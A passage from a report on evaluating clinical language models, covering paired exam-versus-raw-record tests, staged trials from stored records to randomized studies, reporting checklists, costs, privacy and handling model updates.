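A pilot with about 100 cases would give a rough value for *d*. Models' answers vary from run to run, so some cases will be right in only one form by chance. Researchers can measure this variation by running the exam form twice, and reduce it by averaging several runs. The choice of test also matters slightly, because *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact conditional version needs more cases than the ordinary one for the same power.

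Few published comparisons of models use such calculations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analyzing the difference between two models' scores on each question instead of comparing their overall scores. *evalci* (2026) re-analyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

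Doctors would have to take the paired test too, to show whether the raw records are simply harder to read. Because a doctor would remember a case from the first time, each doctor should see half the cases in exam form and the other half in raw form, and a second doctor should see the reverse.

### From stored records to a randomized trial

A model that does well on stored records can move through three further stages, each of which exposes patients to more of its influence.

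| Stage | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Poor accuracy on past patients | Whether the system works with live data |
| Silent running | Slow replies, missing data, constant false alarms | Whether anyone would follow the advice |
| Supervised use | Frequent harm, serious problems in daily use | Rare harm, and whether care improves |
| Randomized trial | A large benefit or harm in the outcome it measures | Rare events, other clinics, newer models |

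Tests on stored records are easy to repeat, so most unsuitable models should fail at this stage. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 reporting checklist for studies of language models in health care, covers these tests. Its items include the model's version, the prompts and how people judged the output, which another team needs to repeat the test.

In a silent trial, the model processes current patients' data while their clinicians work as usual without seeing its output, as in the comparison group of Penda's first study. A silent trial at full load could have shown before launch that AI Consult's replies arrived too late. Withholding the model's warnings from clinicians also creates an ethical problem, as the death of the young adult with chest pain in the comparison group showed. Researchers can have someone review the most serious warnings and intervene, but the trial is then no longer fully silent.

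During supervised use, clinicians see the output and can overrule it. The number of patients limits what this stage can show about safety. When no serious event occurs among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, a study would need about 3,000 patients without an event. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 checklist for early clinical studies of AI decision support, includes items on how users were trained, how often they agreed with the system, what errors occurred and what the developers changed during the study. At Penda, coaching and faster software came before the larger reduction in errors, so omitting those details from a report would have given the model all the credit.

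Of these stages, only a randomized trial can show whether patients do better because of the system. CONSORT-AI, another checklist, covers reports of such trials. All three checklists improve reporting but do not guarantee a good design. For example, a hospital may learn little about its own patients from a study of easy cases, even if the report fully describes how those cases were chosen.

### Cost, privacy, leaked questions and outdated models

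Running the models is usually the cheap part. Running all of MedHELM cost between $805 and $1,850 per model, and the MedHELM preprint estimates $11,739 for an update with nine models. In Kenya, a doctor's answer cost about $3.35 and a model's one or two cents. In a test with raw records, the doctors' time costs more than running the models. If a doctor needs 30 minutes per record, 469 records take about 235 hours. Doctors could save time by answering only a random subset and spending the rest of their time on disputed answers.

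Local computers and private cloud services protect patients' records but limit the choice of models. The MedHELM team could not run its full set of tests on its local machines because the long patient histories needed too much memory. Removing names and dates helps, but the software that de-identified MIMIC-IV also deleted some clinical terms. The MedHELM team suggests using artificial records that imitate the private ones and would be easy to share. These would need checking against real records, since the errors and contradictions that make a record difficult are hard to imitate.

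MedHELM keeps 14 of its 37 datasets private, partly to prevent contamination. Outside researchers submit a model, and the MedHELM team runs it and publishes the score. This prevents most leaks, but outsiders cannot check the answer keys. Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit could not have flagged 65 doubtful keys if the data had been private. A hospital can also draw new cases every few months from patients treated after a model's training ended. These cases cannot have leaked into the training data, but changes in the mix of patients make scores from different periods harder to compare.

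Models change faster than any of these studies can finish. The MedHELM paper, published in January 2026, included no model newer than February 2025. By February 5, 2026, GPT-5 led the project's public ranking, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). Researchers running a trial of a year or more can use one version throughout, which gives a clear result about a model that may be obsolete. This is most reliable with a downloadable model, because a company may withdraw a hosted one.

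Alternatively, the researchers can allow model updates under rules they set in advance. Each new version would first have to pass the same test on stored records, and the researchers would record the date of every change. They could use the 469 paired cases for this test, comparing the old and new models instead of the two forms. But passing would show only that the new model is about as accurate as the old one. Clinicians may follow its advice more or less often if it writes longer answers or sounds more certain, so an update that changes how it communicates needs another period of supervised use.
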